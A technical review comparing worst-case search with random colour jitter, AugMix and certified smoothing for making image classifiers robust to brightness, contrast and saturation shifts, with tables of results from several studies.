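The cleanest test of whether searching for high-loss images helps is the comparison of AugMix with and without worst-of-k. Both methods blend copies of an image altered by the same operations, and both use the same network and the same test. Worst-of-k makes several blended versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Accuracy on bright images was 82.6% without this search and 82.7% with it. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2.1 to +2.3 points, which rules out a large benefit from searching but not a benefit of two points.

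The paper describes its method as Robey and colleagues' worst-of-k with AugMix in place of the learned model, but it does not give k or say whether it picks the worst draw separately for each image. This could matter because Robey and colleagues' pseudocode picks one round of draws for a whole batch, which barely raises the loss. The paper also does not say whether the plain AugMix networks kept the consistency term. If they did and the worst-of-k networks did not, a benefit from searching could have made up for the missing term.

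The methods with a learned variation model can also be compared fairly, since they all use the same generated images. Accuracy on bright images was 78.4% with random draws, 79.8% with worst-of-k and 80.3% with gradient search. The interval for the 1.9-point gain from gradient search over random draws is again wide, from −0.7 to +4.5.

More searching did not improve on this. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres also tried starting gradient search from a random point, which reached 78.2%, and from the worst of k draws, which reached 76.9%. The latter involves the most searching of any method in the trial, yet it scored 3.4 points below plain gradient search, a gap several times larger than either method's spread.

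The more consistent benefit of searching was lower calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A network that is 90% confident on average but right only 71% of the time has a calibration error of at least 19 points. On bright images, gradient search lowered the error from 7.7 to 5.5 points with the learned model, and worst-of-k lowered it from 7.8 to 5.8 with AugMix. Only the reduction with the learned model clearly exceeds what chance would explain (the interval is 0.6 to 3.8 points). Gradient search results also varied less between seeds, which Martínez-Martínez and colleagues count in its favor.

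AugMix beat random brightness by 4.9 points, with an interval of about 1.7 to 8.1, and had less than half the calibration error of random brightness. Unlike the original, this version of AugMix included brightness changes, so its lead must come from the other operations, the blending or the training loss. The paper does not give the range of brightness factors, so it is unclear whether random brightness training reached the levels in the bright test.

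AugMix's lead over gradient search with the learned model, 82.6% against 80.3%, is weaker evidence because AugMix and random brightness used the same PyTorch adjustment in training that produced the test images. The learned model only approximated brightness changes it had learned from examples. Experiments on contrast, and on training with a quarter of the data, produced no clear winner.

### Photographs sorted by brightness and contrast

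Robey and colleagues used photographs that were already dark or bright, so no formula linked the training images to the test images. They measured brightness as an image's mean pixel value and contrast as the gap between its largest and smallest pixel values, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Their dark house-number images have a mean below 0.24, and their bright ones have a mean above 0.71. For the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, whose images they resized to 64 pixels, the cutoffs are 0.16 and 0.67. Low-contrast images in both sets have a gap below 0.31. High-contrast images have a gap above 0.75 for house numbers and above 0.90 for traffic signs.

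Each network learned from the dark or low-contrast photographs and faced the bright or high-contrast ones. A learned variation model supplied the altered copies.

| Test | Standard | Three random copies | Worst-of-10 | Gradient search, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, dark to bright | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
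| Traffic signs, dark to bright | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| Traffic signs, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |

Most of the improvement over standard training comes from the generated images, which the random copies also use. The variation model had learned from unlabelled photographs of both kinds, so it gave the classifier indirect access to bright and high-contrast images that standard training lacked. Worst-of-10 differed from three random copies by only +1.4, +0.2, +2.1 and −1.0 points. Including the unaltered copy of each image used in these experiments, but not the generative network's computation, three random copies take 8 forward and backward passes per image, worst-of-10 takes 13 and gradient search takes 24.

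With a generative network, gradient search ranged from 19 points worse than three random copies to 16.5 points better, apparently depending on details of the experiment. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, attributes gradient search's poor result on house-number contrast to searching near each original image, where difficult versions may be hard to find. The published procedure also starts every search from the same central setting. However, in the trial by Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres, which used test images with artificial brightness changes, gradient search did slightly better than the other methods that used a learned model.

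Robey and colleagues also varied k on the dark-to-bright house numbers. Here k is the number of random copies used in training or, for gradient search, the number of steps.

| k | k random copies | Worst-of-k | Gradient search, k steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 82.6% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 80.3% | 83.2% | 79.9% |
| 50 | 79.7% | 82.5% | 76.3% |

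The result at k = 20 is the most favorable evidence for worst-of-k in these experiments. Worst-of-k was 2.9 points ahead of 20 random copies, even though it needs 23 passes per image rather than 42. It was also 2.0 points ahead of its own result at k = 1.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Random copies and worst-of-k are the same procedure at k = 1, so the half-point gap in that row is due to chance. The paper gives no measure of spread for this table, and its 82.6% for worst-of-10 is far above the 70.9% it reports elsewhere for the same shift. Two points would also be a surprisingly large gain from a search that picks the worst round for a whole batch.

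In a further set of comparisons in the thesis, each averaged over five trials, one random draw did at least as well as the worst of ten in most cases.

| Test | One random draw | Worst-of-10 | Five random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, bright to dark | 68.2% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| House numbers, medium brightness to dark | 77.5% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 60.2% | 58.1% | 62.1% |
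| House numbers, medium to high contrast | 58.4% | 58.3% | 44.0% |
| House numbers, medium to low contrast | 70.6% | 68.1% | 71.9% |
| Traffic signs, dark to bright | 78.5% | 79.1% | 82.0% |
| Traffic signs, low to high contrast | 73.6% | 73.9% | 78.4% |

Worst-of-10 was 0.8 points lower on average across the seven tests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* concludes that a diversity of examples is often more useful than examples chosen for their high loss. The comparison between one draw and ten supports half of this conclusion, since choosing for high loss did not help. The case for diversity is weaker, because five random copies beat one copy in four tests and lost in three, once by 14.4 points. Since the worst-of-10 search again chose by batch, the results also provide little evidence about a search that picks the hardest setting for each image.

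Two of these tests use darker images for testing than for training, the direction that matters for low light. In one, models were trained on bright house numbers and tested on dark ones. Standard training without augmentation scored 33.3%, augmentation with one random draw per image scored 68.2%, and gradient search scored 19.3%.

Tests on images with their color removed partly cover saturation. When networks trained on color house numbers were tested on grey ones, standard training scored 74.5%, one random draw 75.0% and worst-of-10 74.2%, so there was little damage for any method to repair. On traffic signs with the most severe loss of color, standard training scored 69.5%, one random draw 80.3% and worst-of-10 80.6%. Neither result favors searching for the worst draw. The tests also leave out oversaturated images, which make up three of the five saturate severities in ImageNet-C.

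The house-number and traffic-sign experiments of Robey and colleagues can show whether searching improves on random draws, but those draws come from a generative network instead of ordinary color jitter. The experiments do not include AugMix, so they cannot show whether searching beats it.

### Searching through chains of color changes

The largest gains from searching come from Volpi and Murino, whose networks had to cope with millions of possible chains of changes. Their training works as follows:

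1. Start with a list of chains that contains only "no change".
2. Train the network for a while, altering each image with a chain drawn at random from the list.
3. Search for the chain that most reduces the network's accuracy on a sample of training images, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list holds about 100 harmful chains, then finish training with that list.

The network keeps training on the chains of image transformations it handled poorly earlier, so that it still handles them well as it learns new ones. Random augmentation draws from all possible chains. For handwritten digits, each search tried about 100 chains on 1,000 images, and every method updated the network's weights one million times.

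Volpi and Murino tested the networks on unaltered images, on images altered by the most harmful chain of transformations an evolutionary search found, and on other datasets, including SVHN, MNIST-M (handwritten digits over photographic backgrounds) and STL (larger photographs of objects, reduced to 32 pixels).

| Test | Random chains | Chains from random search | Chains from evolutionary search |
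|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, unaltered | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Handwritten digits, most harmful chain | 92.7 ± 0.7% | 97.9 ± 0.5% | 97.7 ± 0.0% |
| Handwritten digits to SVHN | 39.5 ± 1.7% | 47.4 ± 4.8% | 48.9 ± 5.2% |
| Handwritten digits to MNIST-M | 75.1 ± 1.3% | 81.5 ± 1.6% | 81.6 ± 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, most harmful chain | 86.2 ± 1.2% | 86.7 ± 5.0% | 91.3 ± 0.4% |
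| CIFAR-10 to STL | 50.3 ± 0.9% | 52.6 ± 0.7% | 53.4 ± 0.9% |

Training on harmful chains predictably protects against them. The gains on new collections are more informative because those images were not chosen by a search. Evolutionary search was ahead of random chains by 9.4 points on SVHN and 6.5 points on MNIST-M. Simple random search achieved nearly the same gains, so the search method mattered less than keeping a list of harmful chains.

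These gains may not carry over to ordinary brightness changes, because house numbers differ from white digits on black in background, color and typeface as well as brightness. On handwritten digits with random changes of hue and HSV value, a test closer to photometric jitter, random chains scored 98.5%, random search 97.4% and evolutionary search 97.1%. The spreads are large enough that the lead of random chains may be chance, but there is no sign that either search helps.

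In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the networks trained with search also got more training. Networks trained with random chains had 200 passes through the data, while those trained with search had five passes after each of 100 searches, or 500 passes, before the learning rate began to fall. Some of the 3.1-point gain on STL could come from the longer training. On street scenes, where the network labels every pixel, the gap on the most harmful chain was small, with 82.2% for evolutionary search and 81.1% for random chains.

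Work on steering applies the same idea to the strength of single color changes. A steering network predicts from a road image how far to turn the wheel. *AutoJoin* (2022), a training method for such networks, takes its changes from an earlier steering method. Each color change moves one channel (red, green, blue, hue, saturation or value) toward the dark or light end of its range, e:

v′ = α · e + (1 − α) · v

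At α = 0.5, darkening changes a value of 0.4 to 0.2, and lightening changes it to 0.7. The earlier method trained on the strengths at which the current network was least accurate. With standard training, steering accuracy fell from 88% under the mildest lightening of the value channel to 39% under the strongest. Training on the worst strengths kept accuracy under the strongest lightening at 76%. The comparison was with no color training, so random strengths might have achieved much of the same gain. *AutoJoin* starts from clean images and exposes the network to all 15 types of change, without selecting the most harmful one.

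### Snow and rain as a wider check

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on snow and rain, which no brightness or contrast setting can reproduce. They trained on 19,610 traffic-sign images from CURE-TSR, a collection of real and computer-generated signs, and tested at five severities. A learned variation model produced the weather in the training images. Searches used ten draws or ten gradient steps, and each result is again an average over five networks.

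After training on the most severe snow, accuracy on equally severe snow was 76.1% for random draws, 76.2% for worst-of-10 and 75.8% for gradient search. The difference between random draws and gradient search had a p-value of 0.650, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 65% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to +1.9 points, so a large benefit from searching is unlikely.

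When networks trained on mild rain (severity 2) were tested on the most severe rain, gradient search did better than random draws, reaching 70.2% against 66.1% (p = 0.016, with an interval of 1.0 to 7.2 points for the difference). This evidence is weaker than the p-value alone would indicate, because this was one of four such tests, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The comparison also used the best version of each method, chosen after seeing the results.

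The thesis had found the opposite on rain in the same collection. With training images of severities 0 and 1, gradient search scored 63.3% on the most severe rain, against 81.3% for one random draw. The experiments used different training images and variation models, so their accuracies are not comparable, but the reversed ranking is a reason for caution about claiming that gradient search is better in general.

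The choice of range mattered more than the search. After training on the most severe rain, gradient search scored 62.8% on that rain, 7.4 points lower than after training on mild rain. If researchers test only one range, a four-point difference between methods could easily arise because that range suits one method better.

AugMix scored only 29.7% on the most severe rain, against 57.9% for standard training. The researchers had replaced its consistency term with ordinary training on the labels, and its operations do not resemble rain, whereas the variation model had learned to imitate the weather in the test. In the house-number trial, AugMix included the exact brightness adjustment used in the test, and it finished ahead of the learned model. How closely the training changes matched the test changes explains more of the ranking in the two trials than searching for worst-case changes does.

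The calibration benefit seen in the house-number trial did not clearly reappear on snow or rain, where the difference in calibration error between random draws and gradient search had p-values of 0.591 and 0.343, respectively. Gradient search took the longest to train of the methods Martínez-Martínez and colleagues timed, and they recommend random draws from the learned model where efficiency matters.

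### Two-layer networks and 32-pixel images

The networks in the house-number and traffic-sign trials have roughly two million weights, while the ResNet-50 commonly used on ImageNet has about 25 million. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports a small test of whether network design matters, in which four networks with two or three convolutional layers were trained on house numbers of medium brightness and tested on dark ones. The accuracy of worst-of-10 training differed from that of one random draw by 0, +0.4, 0 and −0.5 points. Adding the third convolutional layer raised accuracy by about five points for both methods, without giving either an advantage. All four networks are tiny by current standards, so the test cannot show whether a network with much more capacity would learn more from hard settings.

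In the rotation experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, the advantage of worst-of-10 training over random training was larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. If photometric changes behave similarly, trials on small images would understate the benefit of searching for the worst case.

Results from these small networks could also overstate the benefit of any kind of brightness training. The networks' published designs list no normalization layers, so a brighter image produces larger values throughout the network. This may partly explain why accuracy with standard training fell from 87.4% on dark house numbers to 44.3% on bright ones. Random jitter and worst-case search would improve accuracy less in a network that standardizes each image.

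The choice of images also limits how far the results generalize. Digits and traffic signs have bold shapes, and people design signs to stand out from their backgrounds. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds or bird species, which differ in markings that a 32-pixel image barely records and that a darker or lower-contrast photograph can hide.

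## Accuracy when an adversary picks the brightness and contrast

An image counts toward worst-case accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly at the most harmful setting the adversary can find. A network that misclassifies every image at exactly one of five brightness settings has an average accuracy of 80% and a worst-case accuracy of 0. In the studies below, the adversary usually searches the same kinds of change, over the same ranges, that training used. A good result therefore shows that training achieved its objective, but it does not measure average accuracy on ImageNet-C or on dark photographs.

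### Generalized adversarial training on ImageNet

Hsiung and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a far larger network than those in the small trials, against six kinds of change: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast, and separate pixel changes of at most 4/255. They call the method generalized adversarial training. For each batch of ImageNet photographs it works as follows:

1. Put the six kinds of change in a random order.
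2. Run the seven-step gradient search for the first change.
3. Apply that change, then search for the setting of the next one on the altered image.
4. After all six changes, train on the final image.

Each image needs 43 forward and backward passes, 42 for the search steps and one for the training update, while random jitter needs only one. The ImageNet run took about three days on 64 GPUs. Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from a network that had already gone through pixel-norm adversarial training.

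In the tests, the adversary took ten steps per change within the same ranges (±0.2 for brightness, and factors of 0.7 to 1.3 for "contrast", which here means scaling about zero). Each column after the first gives accuracy when the adversary controls one kind of change.

| Training | Unaltered | Brightness | Contrast | Saturation | Hue | Rotation | Pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
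| Standard | 76.1% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.5% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Pixel-norm adversarial | 62.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 58.4% | 38.1% | 51.0% | 33.5% |
| Generalized adversarial | 60.0% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 51.0% | 56.5% | 25.2% |

The brightness adversary lowers the standard network's accuracy by 6.9 points and the generalized network's by only 2.3. The contrast adversary lowers them by 4.3 and 1.9 points. But the standard network starts 16 points higher, so it is still more accurate under attack, by 11.5 points for brightness and 13.7 for contrast. Standard training is therefore the better choice for someone who expects only brightness changes of up to ±0.2.

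The standard network loses little accuracy on this test, which limits how much any defense could help. Even a network unaffected by brightness would score at most 6.9 points higher than the standard network, unless its accuracy on unaltered images was also higher.

Generalized adversarial training gives higher accuracy than standard training when the adversary combines changes. With hue, saturation and rotation together, the standard network reaches 33.4% accuracy and the generalized one 44.5%. Adding brightness and contrast lowers these to 21.1% and 38.9%. The gap grows from 11.1 to 17.8 points, so most of it comes from hue, saturation and rotation. Hue alone lowers the standard network's accuracy more than any other single photometric change, partly because its range covers the whole color wheel.

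All these figures are upper limits on true worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find more harmful settings. The search method can make a large difference. On CIFAR-10, Hsiung and colleagues attacked a standard network with five changes in random order, leaving out pixel changes. Optimizing the settings one after another fooled the network on 51.1% of the images it had first labelled correctly, compared with 32.3% when all five were optimized at once. For brightness alone, repeated runs of the attack differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

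### Where the lost accuracy comes from

The 16-point drop on unaltered images may not come from photometric training. Generalized adversarial training starts from a ResNet-50 that has had only pixel-norm adversarial training and scores 62.4%, so the starting network probably accounts for about 14 of the 16 points. Generalized adversarial training then continues to add pixel changes to every training image, along with rotations and hue changes.

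Compared with the pixel-norm network, the generalized one gains 4.1 points under the brightness attack and 2.2 under the contrast attack, but loses 2.4 points on unaltered images and 8.3 under pixel changes. Hsiung and colleagues do not report an experiment that starts from a standard network and searches only over brightness and contrast, which would be needed to isolate the accuracy lost to photometric search.

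Their results on house numbers show how much the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on the dataset. The generalized method with a learned order of changes lost little, scoring 93.6% on these images against 95.4% for standard training and 90.3% for pixel-norm training. However, it was only 0.3 points ahead of standard training under the brightness attack (92.5% against 92.2%) and was 1.4 points behind under the contrast attack.

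### Searched changes against random ones prepared in advance

On CIFAR-10, Hsiung and colleagues also compared their method with training on random changes. They altered the training images once, using random settings in a random order, and then ran ordinary adversarial training with norm-bounded pixel changes on the result. In the table, the adversary controls hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast together. It applies them either in a random order or by using gradients to find an order that raises the loss. The last column adds pixel changes.

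| Training | Unaltered | Five changes, random order | Five changes, learned order | With pixel changes, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0% | 46.0% | 29.9% | 0.0% |
| Random changes, standard start | 88.1% | 39.4% | 28.5% | 3.9% |
| Random changes, pixel-norm start | 85.4% | 54.6% | 47.5% | 9.8% |
| Generalized, random order | 83.4% | 71.6% | 67.8% | 20.1% |
| Generalized, learned order | 83.2% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 21.9% |

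The generalized method with random order beats the better random recipe by 17.0 and 20.3 points on the five changes. These are the largest differences between searched and random changes in any photometric experiment described so far, but the two recipes differ in more than the search:

- **Variety.** The random recipe prepares its images in advance, so each altered photograph keeps the settings it drew at the start. Ordinary color jitter draws new settings every time the network sees an image, and the generalized method also finds new ones each time.
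- **Loss.** For the random recipe, Hsiung and colleagues cite TRADES, a form of adversarial training that combines a loss on the image before the pixel changes with a penalty for altering the prediction. The generalized method trains directly on the worst image found. When they tried both losses with the generalized method, TRADES gave lower worst-case accuracy.
- **Computation.** The random recipe searches only over pixel changes, while the generalized method also searches over the five other settings.

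The choice of starting network matters almost as much as the choice of recipe. Starting the random recipe from a pixel-norm network instead of a standard one raised its scores by 15.2 and 19.0 points. When it started from the standard network, the random recipe did worse than standard training on the five changes, even though it had trained on random versions of them. The pixel-norm training that followed is a likely reason, since a network with only that training scored 16.6% and 8.1%.

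The results of Hsiung and colleagues do not show that searching for the order of the changes is essential, although they conclude that searching for both the settings and the order is. The last two rows differ only in how training chose the order, and searching for it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on both tests of the five changes. With a ResNet-50, the search made no difference on one test and raised accuracy by 0.6 points on the other. On house numbers, it raised accuracy by about one point on both. The search helped more when the adversary added pixel changes and also searched for its order. In that case, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 points with the larger network and 3.0 with the ResNet-50, but nearly doubled the training time. No similar comparison isolates the effect of searching for the settings. That would require training with fresh random settings for each image and the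 same loss, starting point and computing time.

### Why pixel changes complicate the comparison

Pixel-norm adversarial training is itself sensitive to the tones of the images it learns from. When Ding and colleagues trained and tested networks at gamma powers from 0.6 to 1.4, the accuracy of standard training hardly changed. With pixel-norm training, accuracy varied widely, both on images without pixel changes and under attack. They plotted the gamma results without giving figures, but they do give figures for a related tone curve:

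x′ = 0.5 ± 0.5 · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

The sign is plus for values above 0.5 and minus for values below it. Ding and colleagues call this transformation saturation, although it does not act on color as such. It leaves values unchanged when p is 2, pushes them toward 0 and 1 when p is above 2, and pushes them toward 0.5 when p is below 2.

| p | Grey 0.4 becomes | Standard training | Pixel-norm training, no pixel changes | Pixel-norm training, under pixel attack |
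|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 0.17 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |

A pixel change of 8/255 is large relative to the differences between tones in a low-contrast image and small relative to those in a high-contrast one. This may be only part of the explanation for the last column, because Ding and colleagues tested a related explanation, the distance between images of different classes, and found it incomplete. When they scaled versions of a handwritten digit dataset so that these distances matched, accuracy under attack still ranged from 91.3% to 98.6%.

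The gamma and tone-curve results show that the drop in accuracy from a pixel-norm component depends on how the training images were exposed and processed. The drop that Hsiung and colleagues measured on ImageNet may therefore differ on a collection of images with different tones.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives a reason to expect a conflict between robustness to pixel changes and robustness to color changes. Its analysis considers very small changes, for which only the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels matters. The harm that pixel changes can do is proportional to the length of g, while the harm that color changes can do depends only on the part of g that lies along directions in which those changes move the image. A network that ignores color changes must have no such part, but it must also keep enough slope along some direction u that separates the classes.

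Suppose u has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along the brightness direction and 0.8 at right angles to it. Suppose also that the slope along u must be at least 1. The shortest g that meets this condition is u itself, with length 1. If g must have no brightness component, the shortest one has length 1/0.8, or 1.25. Ignoring brightness then makes the network at least 25% more sensitive to pixel changes.

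The theorem proves that a conflict exists whenever u partly overlaps the color directions, but its size depends on the overlap. With a brightness component of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the increase is only 0.5%. The argument also holds only for tiny changes, so it doesn't cover a brightness shift of 0.2.

Their experiments show large trade-offs between resisting pixel attacks and resisting color attacks. They trained several existing methods against two pixel attacks and five color attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy under a pixel attack but only 2.9% under ACE, an attack that shifts colors across the whole image. MNG kept 4.7% under the pixel attack and 30.3% under ACE. TaFD, which sends each image to one of several specialized parts of the network according to its spatial frequencies, reached 13.6% and 37.4%. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version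 of ImageNet, TaFD scored only 5.8% under ACE with the same network design, compared with 13.7% for MNG.

More training on pixel attacks may lower accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on the average loss over the seven attacks, only two of which were pixel attacks, and it scored 93.7%. Hsiung and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with pixel changes in every image, and it scored about 82%. The networks and attacks differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Xie and colleagues did not include training on random color changes, so their results do not show whether searching for worst-case changes works better than random jitter.

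Other recent findings are mixed. *The Shape of Events* (2026) compares nine models on images with rotated hues, and the one with pixel-norm adversarial training lost the most accuracy. The paper suggests that such training suppresses fine texture and may make a network depend more on color. In face recognition, *StyleAT* (2026) combines searches over appearance changes and pixel changes, and finds that the pixel search did not reduce robustness to the appearance changes. Neither paper isolates brightness or contrast, but together they suggest that the conflict depends on the task and on how training combines the changes.

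### Guarantees for every setting in a range

An attack that searches for the worst setting can miss it, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no setting in a given range changes the label the classifier gives an image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof, and it is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy.

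Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, obtained certificates for brightness and contrast through randomized smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with a random setting, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the random brightness shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ. If an adversary first shifts the image by b, the same procedure runs on shifts centered on b instead of 0. The two bell curves overlap, so the vote cannot change by more than a known amount. If the leading class wins a share p of the votes, the label is safe for every shift up to

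σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share p of the bell curve below it. With σ = 0.4, a guarantee for every shift within ±0.4 requires the leading class to win at least 84% of the votes. Li and colleagues estimated the vote from 100,000 random copies per image, at 99.9% confidence.

The tests used 500 images from each dataset. In this table, "both" means a shift within ±0.4 together with a scaling factor between 0.6 and 1.4.

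| Dataset and change | Standard network under attack | Smoothed network under attack | Smoothed network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 42.6% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 9.6% | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet, brightness | 18.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, both | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |

On ImageNet, the network smoothed for brightness scored 72.2% on unaltered images, compared with 74.4% for the standard network. In the worst case over twice the brightness range that Hsiung and colleagues used, its accuracy fell by about 2 more points.

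Li and colleagues trained the underlying networks on random changes rather than the worst settings, with a loss term that encourages consistent predictions. High worst-case accuracy for brightness therefore does not require worst-case training. Part of the accuracy comes from the vote over random copies, which ordinary jitter does not use. They say they did not fully explore training methods, and they did not train a version on settings found by search for comparison.

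Widening the random draws by raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered ImageNet accuracy on unaltered images from 73.2% to 69.4% in the brightness test, and certified accuracy from 70.2% to 67.6%. In the contrast test, where the narrower draws gave weaker guarantees, the same change raised certified accuracy from 58.4% to 65.0%.

On standard CIFAR-10 networks, a careful search strengthened the attack much more when it could change both brightness and contrast than when it could change only brightness. With brightness alone, a simple random attack lowered accuracy to 44.4%, and stronger attacks, which included gradient search, lowered it to 42.6%. With both, the random attack lowered accuracy to 21.0%, and the stronger attacks lowered it to 9.6%.

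These certificates assume that pixel values never clip, because the proof needs successive shifts to add up exactly. If values clip at 1, a pixel at 0.9 that is shifted by +0.2 and then by −0.2 ends at 0.8 instead of returning to 0.9. The proof therefore does not cover bright skies or deep shadows whose pixels have reached the maximum or minimum value. The assumption also makes the problem easier than it looks, because a network that standardizes every channel of every image would give the same answer at all of these unclipped settings. Its certified accuracy would equal its accuracy on unaltered images, without needing any random copies.

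Semantify-NN, an earlier method, accounts for clipping. It expresses the image change as extra network layers and computes bounds on the output. According to Li and colleagues, it certified at most 74% of handwritten digits for brightness changes of ±50% and contrast changes of ±5%, and it does not scale to ImageNet. Their method certified 97.6% with both ranges at ±50%, but without accounting for clipping, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

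Gamma needs a different proof because the powers of successive gamma changes multiply, so 1.2 followed by 1.5 gives 1.8. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) introduces random draws suited to this and presents the first classifiers with certificates for gamma. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of 66% for powers from 1 to 2 and for powers from 0.5 to 1, compared with 54% and 61% for a competing method. It also certifies combined gamma and contrast changes. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complicated changes, such as defocus blur and pixelation, and gets results similar to those of *TSS* on several simple ones. Standardizing the image cannot cancel a gamma change, so normalization does not provide the guarantees that these gamma certificates do.

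Li and colleagues trained smoothed networks on random blur, brightness, contrast and translation. They also tested these networks on the highest of the five severity levels in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

| Test | Standard | AugMix | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 53.9% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet, certified for the four changes combined | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

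On ImageNet, the smoothed network has a far better certified score than AugMix, but AugMix is 3.8 points more accurate on corrupted images. AugMix's certified score is zero because the proof failed on every image, which does not mean that an adversary could fool the network on every image. The corruption scores average over many types, including noise and weather, so they do not show which network handles brightness or contrast better.

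## Color jitter and AugMix on ImageNet-C

Published ImageNet-C results for a ResNet-50 include separate brightness and contrast scores for standard training and AugMix. No published study appears to report these scores for random color jitter, or to report saturate scores for all three methods on the same network. AugMix's scores are therefore the clearest baseline for worst-case training to beat.

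### Brightness and contrast scores for a ResNet-50

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with several alternatives. In the table, the last three columns give error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. "Random operations" uses AugMix's operations without its blending or consistency term. AutoAugment uses operations chosen by an automatic search, and here it excludes those that overlap with ImageNet-C. MaxBlur pooling changes the network instead of the training images. The last row adds photographs repainted in the style of other pictures.

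| Training | Error, unaltered images | Brightness | Contrast | Mean of 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 65 | 79 | 80.6 |
| Random operations | 23.6% | 61 | 75 | 76.1 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8% | 56 | 70 | 72.7 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0% | 56 | 68 | 73.4 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 58 | 58 | 68.4 |
| AugMix with stylized images | 25.2% | 59 | 52 | 64.9 |

AugMix improves the contrast score by 21 points and the brightness score by 7. On brightness, AutoAugment and MaxBlur pooling do slightly better.

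The brightness gain may also be an artefact of the baseline. The standard ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's original benchmark paper scored 57 on brightness and 71 on contrast, 8 points better on each than the standard network in the table. Against that older baseline, AugMix gains 13 points on contrast and nothing on brightness. The cause of the gap is unclear, but "standard" training varies. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) mention in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that they left color jittering out of the default ImageNet recipe, so some baselines may already include it. A study of worst-case training needs to train its own baseline, because a borrowed one could make the gain look eight points larger or smaller.

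AugMix's equal scores of 58 do not mean that brightness and contrast are equally hard. AlexNet, the reference network, does far worse on contrast: *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports an accuracy of 40.6% on brightness and 8.4% on contrast. Multiplying AlexNet's error rates by the relative scores gives these approximate error rates:

| Training | Brightness | Contrast |
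|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39% | 72% |
| AugMix | 34% | 53% |

The estimates are rough because the two papers may average over different severities. If brightness changes had no effect on AugMix, its brightness error would fall by about 12 points to 22.4%, its error on unaltered images. Its contrast error would likewise fall by about 31 points if contrast changes had no effect.

AugMix also used about six times as much computation as standard training, because it trained for 180 passes through the data instead of the usual 90, with three copies of each image. Worst-of-10 training for 90 passes would take 5.5 times as much computation as jitter, which is close to AugMix's total, so a comparison at equal compute is practical.

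The brightness corruption in ImageNet-C only makes images brighter. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, also darkened images, multiplying pixel values by factors from 0.5 to 2.9. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 85.8% to 80.0% at a factor of 0.5, 71.6% at 2 and 53.9% at 2.9. AugMix did better than standard training on the altered images, but the paper plots its results without giving exact numbers. The starting accuracy of 85.8% is well above the 76.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for a standard ResNet-50, so the test probably included images from the network's training set.

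There is even less evidence on saturation. AlexNet's accuracy on saturate was 44.3%, slightly higher than on brightness. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports saturate separately, but it compares ResNets with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how they relate. *How to augment your ViTs?* tests AugMix and other training methods on 19 corruptions, including saturate, but reports only the average.

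### Room for improvement in newer networks

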